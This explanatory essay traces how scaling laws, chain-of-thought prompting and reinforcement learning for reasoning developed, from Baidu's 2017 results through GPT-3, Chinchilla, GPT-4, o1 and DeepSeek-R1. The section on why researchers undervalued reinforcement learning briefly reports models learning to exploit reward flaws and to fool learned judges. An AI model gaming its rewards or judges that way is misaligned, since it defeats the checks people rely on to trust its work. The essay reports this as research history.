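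For a model with 15 million weights, filtering helped, and four of the five filters looked likely to stay ahead however long training lasted. With 330 million weights or more, the unfiltered text eventually gave a lower error than all five. Filtering removes useful text along with the junk, and a large model that has already trained on the good pages many times can still learn from the bad ones. Large models even improved when the Stanford team added pages whose words had been shuffled, perhaps because related words still appeared near each other.

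This is not yet a reason to stop filtering. Mohri and colleagues estimate that, for a full archive of 240 trillion tokens, unfiltered text would start to outperform filtered text at around 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP, about 2,000 times their figure for the largest current training runs. The estimate is rough because they extrapolated from samples of at most 10 billion tokens and compared only one of the five filters with unfiltered text across that range of sizes. But unfiltered text overtook filtered text in every comparison they ran with large enough models.

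Alex Paino, who helped pre-train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, said that many algorithms "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". A small test can therefore overrate an idea as easily as underrate it, and researchers who took the transformer's history as a reason to scale up every idea with weak results would waste a lot of compute.

### Can researchers extrapolate from small tests?

Testing a method at several scales is better than testing it at one because it shows how quickly performance improves with scale. In the invented example above, tests at 10<sup>15</sup> and 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP would have shown the new method behind at both scales but catching up. Tom Davidson, who studies how fast AI might advance, argues that researchers can often extrapolate from small experiments in this way, and notes that progress has not slowed even though few groups can afford the largest runs.

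Josephson, a co-author of the Chicago experiments, agrees in part but replies that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory may now use hundreds of top-end chips. That is enough to reveal many effects that an independent researcher would never see.

The 2022 study of mixture of experts shows that testing a method at many sizes can still mislead researchers. Clark's team did what Davidson recommends and tested models across five orders of magnitude in size. They also advised others never to extrapolate from a single size. Their curves still led to the wrong conclusion because they varied the size of the models but not the amount of training text. A scaling study can only show how a method responds to the quantities that researchers vary, and in 2022 it was not obvious which quantities to vary.

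Ideas whose gains grow with compute become easier to notice as compute budgets rise. Forethought gives the example of the transformer. If nobody had invented it until 2026, even a badly built one would beat an LSTM by so much that no amount of careful tuning could hide the difference. In 2016, when its inventors were getting results no better than those of the best recurrent networks, a few poor settings could have hidden its advantage completely.

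## When did researchers see a jump in capability coming?

DeepMind's 2022 study of mixture of experts tested models at many sizes and still went wrong, but tests of the same kind have also produced the most accurate forecasts in AI. Researchers fit a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's error to its size, training data and compute, and use it to predict the error of models that nobody has built yet. A team at the Chinese search company Baidu showed in 2017 that such formulas hold in several fields. In 2020, OpenAI became the first to rely on one when deciding to build a very large model.

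### An overlooked result at Baidu

Baidu's engineers could improve a product by designing a better network, which requires a good idea, or by buying more data and chips. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) tried to find out how much accuracy the extra data and chips would bring. They divided the data for each of four tasks into portions, each about twice as large as the one before, and searched for each portion's best network size, meaning the one with the lowest error on new examples. The experiments used about 50 years of GPU time.

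For every task, error fell as a power of the amount of data *m*, following *αm*<sup>−*β*</sup>, where *α* and *β* are constants that depend on the task. A larger *β* means error falls faster.

| Task | *β* | Fall in error with ten times the data |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next word | 0.066 | 14% |
| Translation | 0.128 | 26% |
| Speech recognition | 0.299 | 50% |
| Image recognition | 0.309 | 51% |

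Hestness and colleagues concluded that language models would need far more data to improve much, so a reader in 2017 could easily have expected scale to help speech and image models first.

They also found that better designs lowered the error curve without making it steeper. Two quite different recurrent networks had almost the same exponent, and so did one network trained with two different optimizers. So they suggested comparing designs on small data sets and scaling up the best one. But all their language models were recurrent. In the MIT group's later measurements, the transformer's error fell faster with compute than the LSTM's, so small-scale comparisons would have undervalued the transformer, the design that mattered most.

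The Morning Paper's *Deep learning scaling is predictable, empirically* (2018), a review on a computer science blog, recommended that companies use the Baidu paper to plan, by finding a model that suits the problem and then scaling it. Gregory Diamos, one of the Baidu team, described the result to Nutanix (2024), a software company, as "a very simple, very consistent relationship". People who understood the result still had little reason to think that slightly better next-word prediction would bring new abilities.

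### A formula for language models

Dario Amodei had worked at Baidu on a speech recogniser whose errors followed a similar curve. He later guided the OpenAI project that Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) described in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion weights on up to 23 billion tokens and measured how well each model predicted the next token. A model's error on a token was −ln *p*, where *p* was the probability it gave the correct token, and its overall error *L* was the average over all the tokens it was tested on. A model that always gave the correct token a 10% chance would have an error of 2.3.

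With plenty of text and a well-chosen network size, the error depended on training compute *C*, in FLOP, as

*L* = (2.68 × 10<sup>28</sup> / *C*)<sup>0.05</sup>

Ten times as much compute multiplies the error by 10<sup>−0.05</sup>, or 0.89. For a model trained with 3.14 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, the amount OpenAI used for GPT-3 later that year, the formula gives an error of 1.76. For a model trained with a thousandth of that compute, it gives 2.49. The larger model would typically give the correct token a 17% chance, and the smaller one 8%.

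The curve OpenAI later fitted to GPT-3 and smaller versions of it gives 1.73 at the same compute. The two curves were probably based on different mixes of text, so the close match is partly luck, but the forecast was clearly good.

Kaplan and colleagues also advised that for every tenfold increase in compute, the network should be made about five times larger and trained on only about twice as much text. "Big models may be more important than big data," they wrote. They warned that "smooth improvements in language model loss" (the technical word for the model's prediction error) "may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability".

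### GPT-3 and its critics

Four months later, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) introduced GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They justified building it partly by Kaplan's smooth curve. Lower error usually went with better results on language tasks, so they thought few-shot learning might also improve with scale. In few-shot learning, a model does a new task after reading a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. This had barely worked before. GPT-2, OpenAI's previous model, got 4% on one set of factual questions without training for the task.

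GPT-3 had 175 billion weights, ten times as many as any earlier model without experts or similar shortcuts. Following Kaplan's advice, OpenAI trained it on relatively little text for its size, 300 billion tokens. The error continued to follow the earlier trend for another two orders of magnitude of compute, with at most a slight departure. The benchmark scores were less uniform:

| Test | Best earlier system | GPT-3, few-shot |
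|---|---|---|
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 68.0% | 86.4% |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 68.0% | 71.2% |
| Real search questions (Natural Questions) | 44.5% | 29.9% |
| Best ending for a story or instructions (HellaSwag) | 85.6% | 79.3% |

Most of the earlier systems had been trained specifically for these tests. A group of researchers had pointed to the small gains from recent larger models and argued that enlarging hardware and data by orders of magnitude "is not the path forward". The LAMBADA result was evidence against that argument.

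Arithmetic improved abruptly between the two largest models in the GPT-3 series. The smaller of the two, with 13 billion weights, solved two-digit additions and subtractions only about half the time and other arithmetic problems less than 10% of the time. The larger, GPT-3 itself, got every two-digit addition right and 80.2% of three-digit ones. None of the models could spell a word backwards.

OpenAI released the GPT-3 paper with no blog post or publicity, and the first reactions were cool. nostalgebraist (2020), a pseudonymous machine learning practitioner who had written a lot about GPT-2, called it disappointing. nostalgebraist saw GPT-3 as only a bigger GPT-2 and few-shot learning as a roundabout way to score points on benchmarks. nostalgebraist also argued that the gains from size had already flattened out on many tests, and that in practice a few days spent preparing training examples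 for the exact task would beat any clever prompt.

A reader replied that OpenAI had made a prediction with GPT-2 and had now confirmed it. Another asked what the critic would have predicted for a model of 175 billion weights. The critic answered that anybody would expect better scores from extending the existing trend. The two sides largely agreed about the forecast but disagreed about its value. The critic was wrong about the usefulness of a model that needs no special training for each task, as became clear in 2022 with ChatGPT, which people operate by typing instructions.

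Opinion of GPT-3 changed within months, once people outside OpenAI could try it. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that workshop participants found it remarkable that such abilities came only from increasing the model's size and training data. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) described the model's behaviour as surprising. According to *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, a 2022 essay by the independent writer Gwern Branwen, researchers who had scoffed in May 2020 were soon explaining that the result had been obvious. The GPT-3 paper won a best-paper award half a year after it appeared.

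### Who had bet on scale?

Branwen wrote a longer essay, *The Scaling Hypothesis*, in 2020, when opinion was still divided. It describes OpenAI's leaders as making a start-up's bet on the hypothesis, which their rivals did not believe. In its account, Google Brain wanted methods it could soon put into products. DeepMind had the money and the chips but thought it would have to discover a separate algorithm for each mental ability. OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever said that the ideas had all existed and that the field had lacked data, compute and the conviction that combining them would work.

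This is an outsider's interpretation of what other companies believed, and it is slightly oversimplified. Shazeer had proposed a giant transformer to Google's executives years before, and several companies were building steadily larger language models, the biggest with 17 billion weights. OpenAI then built a model ten times as large, at an estimated cost of about $5 million, partly on the basis of a fitted curve.

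Even believers in scale were surprised. Judging by the largest models of 2019 and early 2020, Branwen had expected progress to slow before 100 billion weights. According to the essay, no one Branwen knew of had predicted, in numbers, where the new abilities would appear.

Branwen also writes that GPT-3 halved GPT-2's error, but the comparison seems to mix two units. GPT-2's figure of 3.3 is in bits and equals 2.3 in the units used for GPT-3. GPT-3's figure of 1.73 is about a quarter lower. This modest and predictable fall in error accompanied a change in abilities that few people expected.

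### The wrong amount of data

Kaplan's formula correctly predicted the error of a model built to OpenAI's recipe, but the recipe divided compute poorly between model size and training data. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed this in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) by training more than 400 models on between 5 and 500 billion tokens. They found that a network twice as large should be trained on twice as much text. They tested this by training Chinchilla, which used the same compute as DeepMind's existing model, Gopher, but had a quarter of the weights.

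| Model | Weights | Training tokens | Tokens per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | about 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

Chinchilla beat both larger models on a wide range of tests, and its 67.5% on MMLU was more than seven points above Gopher's score.

Under the rule of 20 tokens per weight, OpenAI should have used GPT-3's compute to train a network less than a third as large on more than three times as much text. Training takes about 6 FLOP per weight per token, so a network of *N* weights trained on 20*N* tokens needs 120*N*<sup>2</sup> FLOP. Setting this equal to GPT-3's 3.14 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP gives *N* ≈ 51 billion and about a trillion tokens.

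*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces the mistake to how Kaplan's team estimated the best split between network size and data. They extrapolated from the early part of training runs, which favoured large networks trained briefly. Baidu's earlier results conflicted with this, because the best network size grew more slowly than the amount of data. Kaplan and colleagues mentioned the conflict but did not resolve it.

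The same mistake led them to suspect a ceiling. If text grew as slowly as they advised, the error predicted by their formula for compute would eventually fall below the lowest error possible under their formula for data. They conjectured that transformers might reach their best possible performance where the two formulas met, at 9 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP and a trillion weights, give or take a factor of ten. The largest training runs today use more than a hundred times that much compute, and models are still improving. When text grows in step with network size, the two formulas almost agree and the apparent ceiling disappears.

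*Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) partly reconstructed Hoffmann's data and found that the published margins of error were far too narrow, although a new fit still supported a ratio of about 20 training tokens per parameter. That ratio minimises error for a given training budget, but a developer who expects many users may prefer a smaller model trained on much more text, because it costs less to run.

### What OpenAI could predict about GPT-4

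By 2023 the largest training runs were too expensive for trial and error. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes methods that behave the same way at every size, so that cheap runs could reveal what the expensive one would do. The company fitted the formula

*L* = *aC*<sup>*b*</sup> + *c*

to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The constant *c* stands for error that no model can remove. Kaplan's formula for compute had no such term. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after the run began, without using any of its partial results, and GPT-4's final error on a body of the company's own code landed very close to it.

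OpenAI also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve the short programming problems in HumanEval. It based the forecasts on models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute and registered them before training finished. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were accurate for five of the groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

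This method works only for problems that small models sometimes solve, because otherwise there is no curve to extend. To estimate low success rates, OpenAI let each model try each problem many times, and it kept only the problems that every model had solved at least once.

Some skills even got worse as models grew. In a test called Hindsight Neglect, the model must judge whether a person was right to accept a bet, regardless of how the bet turned out. OpenAI's earlier models did worse on this test as they grew, but GPT-4 did well, so anyone extending the trend from the smaller models would have wrongly predicted failure. The report also gives no advance forecast for the result that attracted the most attention, a simulated bar exam on which GPT-3.5 scored in the bottom 10% of test takers and GPT-4 in the top 10%.

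### Do abilities appear suddenly?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), by Jason Wei and colleagues at Google and elsewhere, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. The paper listed dozens of examples, including GPT-3's arithmetic scores, which stayed near zero over a wide range of model sizes and then rose steeply.

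Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo at Stanford replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that most of the jumps came from the scoring. Many tests give no credit for a partly correct answer. Suppose an answer has five symbols and a model gets each one right with the same probability, independently of the others. The whole answer is then right with that probability raised to the fifth power:

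| Chance of getting each symbol right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 99% | 95% |

The first column rises steadily, while the second stays low for a long time and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and his co-authors gave GPT-3 partial credit on arithmetic, most of the sudden improvement became gradual. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on one large collection of tests appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules.

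The argument explains a lot, but people doing arithmetic need the whole answer to be right, so the jump is real for them even if the underlying progress is smooth. Forecasters can sometimes find the smooth quantity in advance, as OpenAI had done for programming by using the logarithm of the success rate, which changes steadily even when successes are rare.

Scores on multiple-choice tests are harder to forecast. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) points out that the score depends on how the probability a model gives the right option compares with the probabilities it gives a few specific wrong ones. The probability of the right option may grow smoothly while those of the wrong ones fluctuate, and a forecaster has to predict both.

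The dispute over whether capabilities improve smoothly matters less in 2026 than it did, because both sides can be right about the same model. Smooth curves often underlie sudden jumps, but developers still cannot reliably list the new skills of a much larger model before they train it. Scoring with partial credit would not remove the surprise on the Hindsight Neglect task, because the trend itself changed direction.

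### Forecasting benchmark scores

People who forecast scores for the whole field must also guess what methods developers will use. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores that any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by June 2022. He published the outcome a year later in *AI Forecasting*.

| Benchmark | Forecast | Outcome |
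|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| Academic subjects (MMLU) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in video | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.1% |

The forecasters were nearly right about video and slightly too optimistic about altered images. They badly underestimated language models, and did not expect a score of about 50% in mathematics until 2025. Chinchilla had the best MMLU score, so part of the forecasters' error came from a better training method that DeepMind published after they made their forecasts.

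In a 2022 essay, Branwen correctly predicted that video generation would improve rapidly. Branwen also predicted that the number of weights in ordinary models would stop growing as developers adopted Chinchilla's lesson, and that the largest companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models. ChatGPT appeared a few months later and its rivals hurried to follow. Branwen later called the last prediction the most important one that was wrong. A sceptic's forecast did worse. *larger language models may disappoint you* argued that bigger models would not be smart in any way that GPT-3 was not, and that little would come of their abstract reasoning. GPT-4's exam results were early evidence against it.

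More recent trend lines have generally been too low. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to do it, and estimates the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate. In March 2025 the figure was about one hour. METR put its long-run doubling time at seven months, but noted that since 2024 it had been closer to four. Over the next twenty months, doubling every seven months would have brought the figure to about 7 hours, and doubling every four months would have brought it to 32.

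In November 2026 METR reported, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours. The faster trend line came much closer to this figure than the slower one, although the comparison is rough because METR had switched to new and harder tasks. METR now estimates a doubling time of 3.6 months. In 2025, two forecasters with the same data could have made predictions that differed more than fourfold just by starting the trend in different years.

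Epoch AI's combined scale shows a similar but milder pattern. In September 2026, Epoch AI calculated that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points above the previous record, and Epoch AI judged that this was above the earlier trend.

### Why average error is easier to forecast

OpenAI forecast GPT-3 and GPT-4 by measuring many smaller transformers and extrapolating to more compute. No one could have made a similar forecast for the transformer itself in 2016, because there were no earlier transformers to measure. In 2021, the forecasters who underestimated future AI progress in mathematics had a trend to extrapolate, but developers then changed the method that had produced it.

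A model's overall error is also an average over billions of tokens, so no single skill affects it much. Branwen gives the example of a sentence about Janelle and ice cream, in which a model must choose between "he" and "she". He estimates that always choosing correctly, rather than guessing, lowers the average error by less than 0.02 bits per character. That improvement would be almost invisible on a graph of total error, but any reader would notice it immediately. Skills that matter more, such as following an argument over several pages, may change the average even less. So although OpenAI could forecast GPT-4's error closely, it still had to test the finished model to find out what it could do.

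## Why did chain-of-thought prompting and reinforcement learning for reasoning take years to matter?

OpenAI forecast GPT-3's prediction error well, but users discovered one of the model's most useful properties by trial and error. GPT-3 usually failed at multiplication when it had to answer immediately, but could often succeed if it first wrote out the steps, now called a chain of thought. Researchers had been teaching networks to write out intermediate steps since 2017, yet OpenAI's o1, which made training for this kind of reasoning famous, came out only in September 2024.

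### Written-out working before 2022

In *Program Induction by Rationale Generation* (2017), Ling, Yogatama and colleagues collected about 100,000 multiple-choice algebra problems, each with a written explanation of the solution. They trained a small recurrent network to write the explanation before choosing an answer, and gave it 22 operations, such as addition and square roots, so that its arithmetic would be exact. It got 36.4% of the test problems right, compared with 20% for guessing among the five options. Standard networks with attention did no better than guessing.

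Most of the problems that Ling and colleagues' method solved needed only one or two operations, such as working out how many cakes make 120 slices at 10 slices each. They called producing longer explanations "still an unsolved problem". But they found that their method could not learn the task without explanations, because too many possible calculations could lead to any given answer.

GPT-3 could write out its reasoning without special training. *NN Inner Monologue*, a page on Gwern Branwen's website, dates the discovery of this ability to July 2020 and credits early users of OpenAI's interface and of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on GPT-3. They set up a fictional dialogue in which a character solved the problem step by step. In *You can probably amplify GPT3 directly*, one player described getting the model to add up a list of numbers by splitting the job between separate sessions.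 The method took patience, and a reader who pasted in the same opening question got a muddled answer. Enthusiasts discussed the trick widely but had no benchmark score to show others.

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school mathematics problems with solutions in ordinary English, and trained versions of GPT-3 on it. A version with 6 billion weights solved 20.6% of the test problems when it wrote out a solution first, and 5.2% when it gave only the answer. Accuracy rose slowly with model size. By extending the trend, Cobbe and colleagues estimated that a model would need 10<sup>16</sup> weights to solve 80%, about 57,000 times as many as GPT-3 had.

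*Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues at Google, 2021) explained why writing out intermediate steps might help. A transformer does the same amount of computation for each token it writes, however hard the question is. If it must answer immediately, the whole calculation has to fit within that amount. Each token it writes before the answer gives it another round of computation, and the text also stores intermediate results. To add 29 and 57, the model wrote that 9 + 7 gives 6 with 1 to carry, then that 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8, and then the answer, 86.

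Nye and colleagues called the intermediate steps a model writes before its answer a scratchpad. With four examples in the prompt, a model with 137 billion weights evaluated 20.1% of polynomials correctly using a scratchpad and 8.8% without one. On long addition, scratchpads worked only for models above a certain size. A large model trained on only 374 real programming tasks predicted the programs' output correctly 5% of the time with a scratchpad and 10% without one. So a researcher with a small model or little data could easily have concluded that scratchpads were useless.

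### Chain-of-thought prompting

In January 2022, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, showed that a very large model needs no extra training to reason in steps. It is enough to put a few worked examples in the prompt. The table shows one of their examples, slightly shortened:

| Part of the text | Ordinary prompt | Chain-of-thought prompt |
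|---|---|---|
| Example question | Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. How many has he now? | The same |
| Example answer | 11 | Roger had 5. Two cans of 3 make 6. 5 + 6 = 11. |
| New question | A cafeteria had 23 apples, used 20 and bought 6. How many has it now? | The same |
| Model's answer | 27 (wrong) | 23 − 20 = 3, and 3 + 6 = 9 (right) |

Wei and colleagues wrote eight examples of step-by-step reasoning and used the same eight for four sets of mathematics problems. Chain-of-thought prompting helped only models with roughly 100 billion weights or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than when they answered directly.

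"Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" also tested other explanations for the gain. Having the model write only an equation before the answer helped little on GSM8K. Having it write a row of dots, which gave it extra computation but no content, did not help, and neither did writing the steps after the answer. Of 50 correct answers from one model, all but two had sound reasoning.

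Four months later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, dispensed with the worked examples. They added the sentence "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write, and then asked it for the final answer. Their comparison on GSM8K covers a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions and PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights:

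| Prompt | GPT-3 version | PaLM |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 10.4% | 12.5% |
| Eight examples with answers only | 15.6% | 17.9% |
| Question and "Let's think step by step" | 40.7% | 43.0% |
| Eight examples with steps | 48.7% | 56.9% |

One added sentence roughly quadrupled the score. It did not improve answers to commonsense questions, and its effect also depended on the model's size. A commenter on the forum post *Impact of "Let's think step by step is all you need"* tried it on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, and reported that it "failed miserably every time".

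### How developers trained models to reason

To learn to reason in steps without special prompts, a model needs good worked solutions to train on, but these are slow and expensive for people to write. The model can instead write its own. The developer gives it questions with known answers and has it attempt each one, often many times. A program checks only the final answers, so nobody needs to mark the individual steps. The developer then updates the weights to make the successful attempts more likely and repeats the cycle with the improved model.

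An early version of this cycle came two months after chain-of-thought prompting. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) prompted GPT-J with a few worked examples, kept the solutions that ended in the right answer, and trained the model on them. When the model failed on a question, *STaR* gave it the answer, asked for working that led there, and trained it on that working as if it had found the solution unaided. The cycle was repeated until the results stopped improving.

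STaR raised GPT-J's score on GSM8K from 3.1% with worked examples to 10.7%, compared with 5.8% when the model was trained to give answers directly. On multiple-choice commonsense questions, STaR reached 72.5%, nearly matching the 73.0% of a GPT-3 model 30 times as large that was trained to answer directly.

Zelikman and colleagues pointed out that their method approximates a standard form of reinforcement learning. If the goal is to maximise the expected number of correct answers *J*, the direction in which to change the weights is

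∇*J* = Σ E[ 1(correct) · ∇ log *p*(attempt) ]

The sum runs over the questions, E is the average over the model's attempts, and *p* is the probability the model gave to an attempt. The factor 1(correct) is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so only correct attempts contribute. They recommended that others study this connection more closely.

Cobbe and colleagues trained a second network, called a "verifier", to check solutions. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each as right or wrong by its final answer, and trained the verifier to predict the label. On a new problem, the system generated 100 solutions and submitted the one that the verifier rated highest. This helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger. With more than 400 solutions per problem, accuracy began to fall because the search started to find wrong solutions that the verifier rated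 highly. *RL-STaR* (2024) lists many descendants of STaR, including V-STaR, which trains a verifier on the model's own right and wrong solutions.

### o1 and DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) compares it with GPT-4o, the company's general model at the time, with one attempt per question on the tests scored in percentages:

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 |
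|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics for top US school students (AIME) | 9.3% | 74.4% |
| Expert-level science questions (GPQA) | 50.6% | 77.3% |
| Competitive programming rating (Codeforces) | 808 | 1,673 |
| Academic subjects (MMLU) | 88.0% | 90.8% |

o1 improved on GPT-4o much more on problems that take many steps than on MMLU, where GPT-4o already did well. OpenAI said it had used a large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm but did not describe the algorithm. Accuracy on AIME rose steadily with more of this training and with more time to reason. When a trained scoring network chose among 1,000 attempts at each question, o1's AIME score rose to 93%.

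The Chinese company DeepSeek published its method four months later in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its researchers started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had only been pre-trained, and used no human-written solutions. At each step, the model attempted 32 questions 16 times each. Simple rules checked whether a mathematical answer matched the known one or whether a program passed its tests.

The algorithm, GRPO, compares each attempt with the others at the same question. If *r* is an attempt's reward, its advantage is

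*A* = (*r* − mean) / (standard deviation)

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right and, ignoring any reward for correct formatting, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right attempt gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The update makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If only one attempt is right, its advantage is 3.87. If none is right, all 16 get the same reward, so the model learns nothing from the question.

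DeepSeek ran this for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts. The model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME. Its answers grew longer during training, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, although nobody had shown it how. It also mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning and was poor at ordinary writing.

DeepSeek therefore trained the released model, R1, in further stages, using some example solutions and rewards for helpfulness. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* that an early intermediate version scored only 59.0% on AIME, which they attribute to the small number of examples. More reinforcement learning brought the final model to 79.8%.

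### Why researchers undervalued the route

Reinforcement learning can only reward successes that occur, and for years the models succeeded too rarely. Suppose that a problem takes ten steps, that an error in any step spoils the answer, and that the model gets 16 attempts:

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of solving the problem | Chance of at least one success in 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
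| 50% | 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% | 37% |
| 90% | 35% | 99.9% |

A moderate improvement in the base model can turn a very sparse training signal into a plentiful one. Zelikman and colleagues found that GPT-2 was too weak for STaR to get started even on arithmetic. They expected better results from a stronger model than GPT-J, but could not easily use one because they needed a model with public weights and training code.

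Weak models don't fully explain the delay, since PaLM could solve more than half of GSM8K by the spring of 2022 when prompted with worked examples. Google had a model strong enough to learn from its own correct solutions to school math problems. But this training would have been expensive. Wei and colleagues warned that models of this size were costly to run, and sampling many long solutions multiplies the cost.

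Reinforcement learning also had a reputation for being unstable and for teaching models to exploit flaws in the reward. Early experiments partly justified this. When Zelikman and colleagues sampled more varied attempts from GPT-J, it more often reached right answers through bad reasoning. After training on those attempts, the steps it wrote for arithmetic problems became meaningless. Even in 2025, DeepSeek's researchers avoided learned judges for reasoning tasks because models found ways to fool them. They also had to limit how much each update could change the model, and a loose limit risked instability while a tight one hurt performance. Exact checking removed much of the danger, but it worked only for tasks with checkable answers.

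Meanwhile, writing out steps looked like a trick for getting better answers from a trained model. *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a survey from late 2022, classified chain of thought as a form of prompting. *Notes on Teaching GPT-3 Adding Numbers*, a blog post from MIT, said that designing such prompts "feels more like art than science". Researchers could reasonably expect the trick to lose its value once models improved enough to answer directly.

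The weakness of the models seems to have mattered most. It explains why STaR, a sound experiment from March 2022, scored only 10.7% on school mathematics, which was too low to persuade a company to spend heavily. But STaR and R1 differ in algorithm, compute and data as well as in their base models, so comparing them can't show how much each factor contributed.

### Does the training add ability or draw it out?

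Since 2025 researchers have disputed whether reinforcement learning teaches a model new reasoning or only makes it use what it learned in pre-training. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, describes a 2025 finding that the trained model does better than the base model when each gets one attempt, but that the base model catches up when each gets many attempts and needs only one success. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) sets out the theory behind the second view, which is that training can reward only what the base model already produces with some probability, so it makes some of those outputs more likely but adds no new ones.

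*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tested this on a model with 1.5 billion weights. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 29 GSM8K problems that it had previously got wrong. The original model also solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each, although only 23.5% of its attempts succeeded. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) found that, in some cases, fixing just the first two tokens of a base model's answer could bring it close to the performance of its trained counterpart.

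*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) takes the argument furthest. Training on only 1,000 examples had produced a model that matched o1-preview, the early version of o1, at reasoning. The paper concludes from this that pre-training sets the ceiling and that no later training can bring out an ability the model never acquired. The result shows that good reasoning was easy to draw out of that model, but it is little evidence of a ceiling, because matching o1-preview doesn't show where further training stops helping.

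Other evidence suggests that reinforcement learning can also add abilities the base model lacks. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* includes an experiment in which trained models produced solutions that the base model did not. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, 2,000 further steps after an apparent plateau raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, a modest gain in reasoning on top of a larger one from better formatting. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* suggests that the effect may depend on the task. Training makes the base model reliable on tasks where it already succeeds sometimes, and may produce something new near the edge of its competence. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) tries to predict from the base model what later training can achieve.

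The distinction matters less for capabilities than it first appears. Pre-training may well have supplied every component, but only the trained model could reliably complete tasks that combine many of them. If a task consisted of ten problems, each as hard for the base model as those 29, the base model would solve each one 23.5% of the time and complete the whole task about once in two million attempts. A model that solved each problem 95% of the time would complete it 60% of the time. Trying each problem 64 times doesn't help either, unless something can pick out the right answer.

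Recent results make it hard to argue that reasoning models have a low ceiling. In May 2026, a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open mathematical problem in one attempt, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026). The model could not have copied the solution from its training text, though it could have combined methods it had seen there.

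The dependence on scale is clearer for prompting than for training. In 2022, prompting for steps needed a very large model. The public evidence on training is scattered. The attempt with GPT-2 failed, GPT-J improved a little, and DeepSeek-V3-Base improved enormously. These results suggest that stronger base models gain more, but the experiments differ too much to fit a curve. DeepSeek also trained much smaller models on R1's reasoning, and they then beat their original versions, so a small model may be able to use a skill that it could not have discovered alone.

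### What was visible in 2022

By the end of 2022, the estimate that a model would need 10<sup>16</sup> weights to solve 80% of GSM8K already looked wrong. Kojima and colleagues quote a score of 74.4% for PaLM when it wrote many chains of thought and took the most common answer. PaLM had less than a 10,000th as many weights as the estimate required. Anyone who compared the two figures could see that extra computation when answering was replacing an enormous increase in size.

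Wei and colleagues recognized some of the implications, writing that standard prompting gives only "a lower bound on the capabilities of large language models". They also noted that having people write enough worked solutions for training would be expensive, and suggested that synthetic data might solve the problem. Two months later, STaR demonstrated a way to do this by repeatedly training a model on its own solutions that reached correct answers. However, no published experiment had run this process at length on a very large model, and the scores on school mathematics gave no reason to expect that doing so would produce competition-level results.

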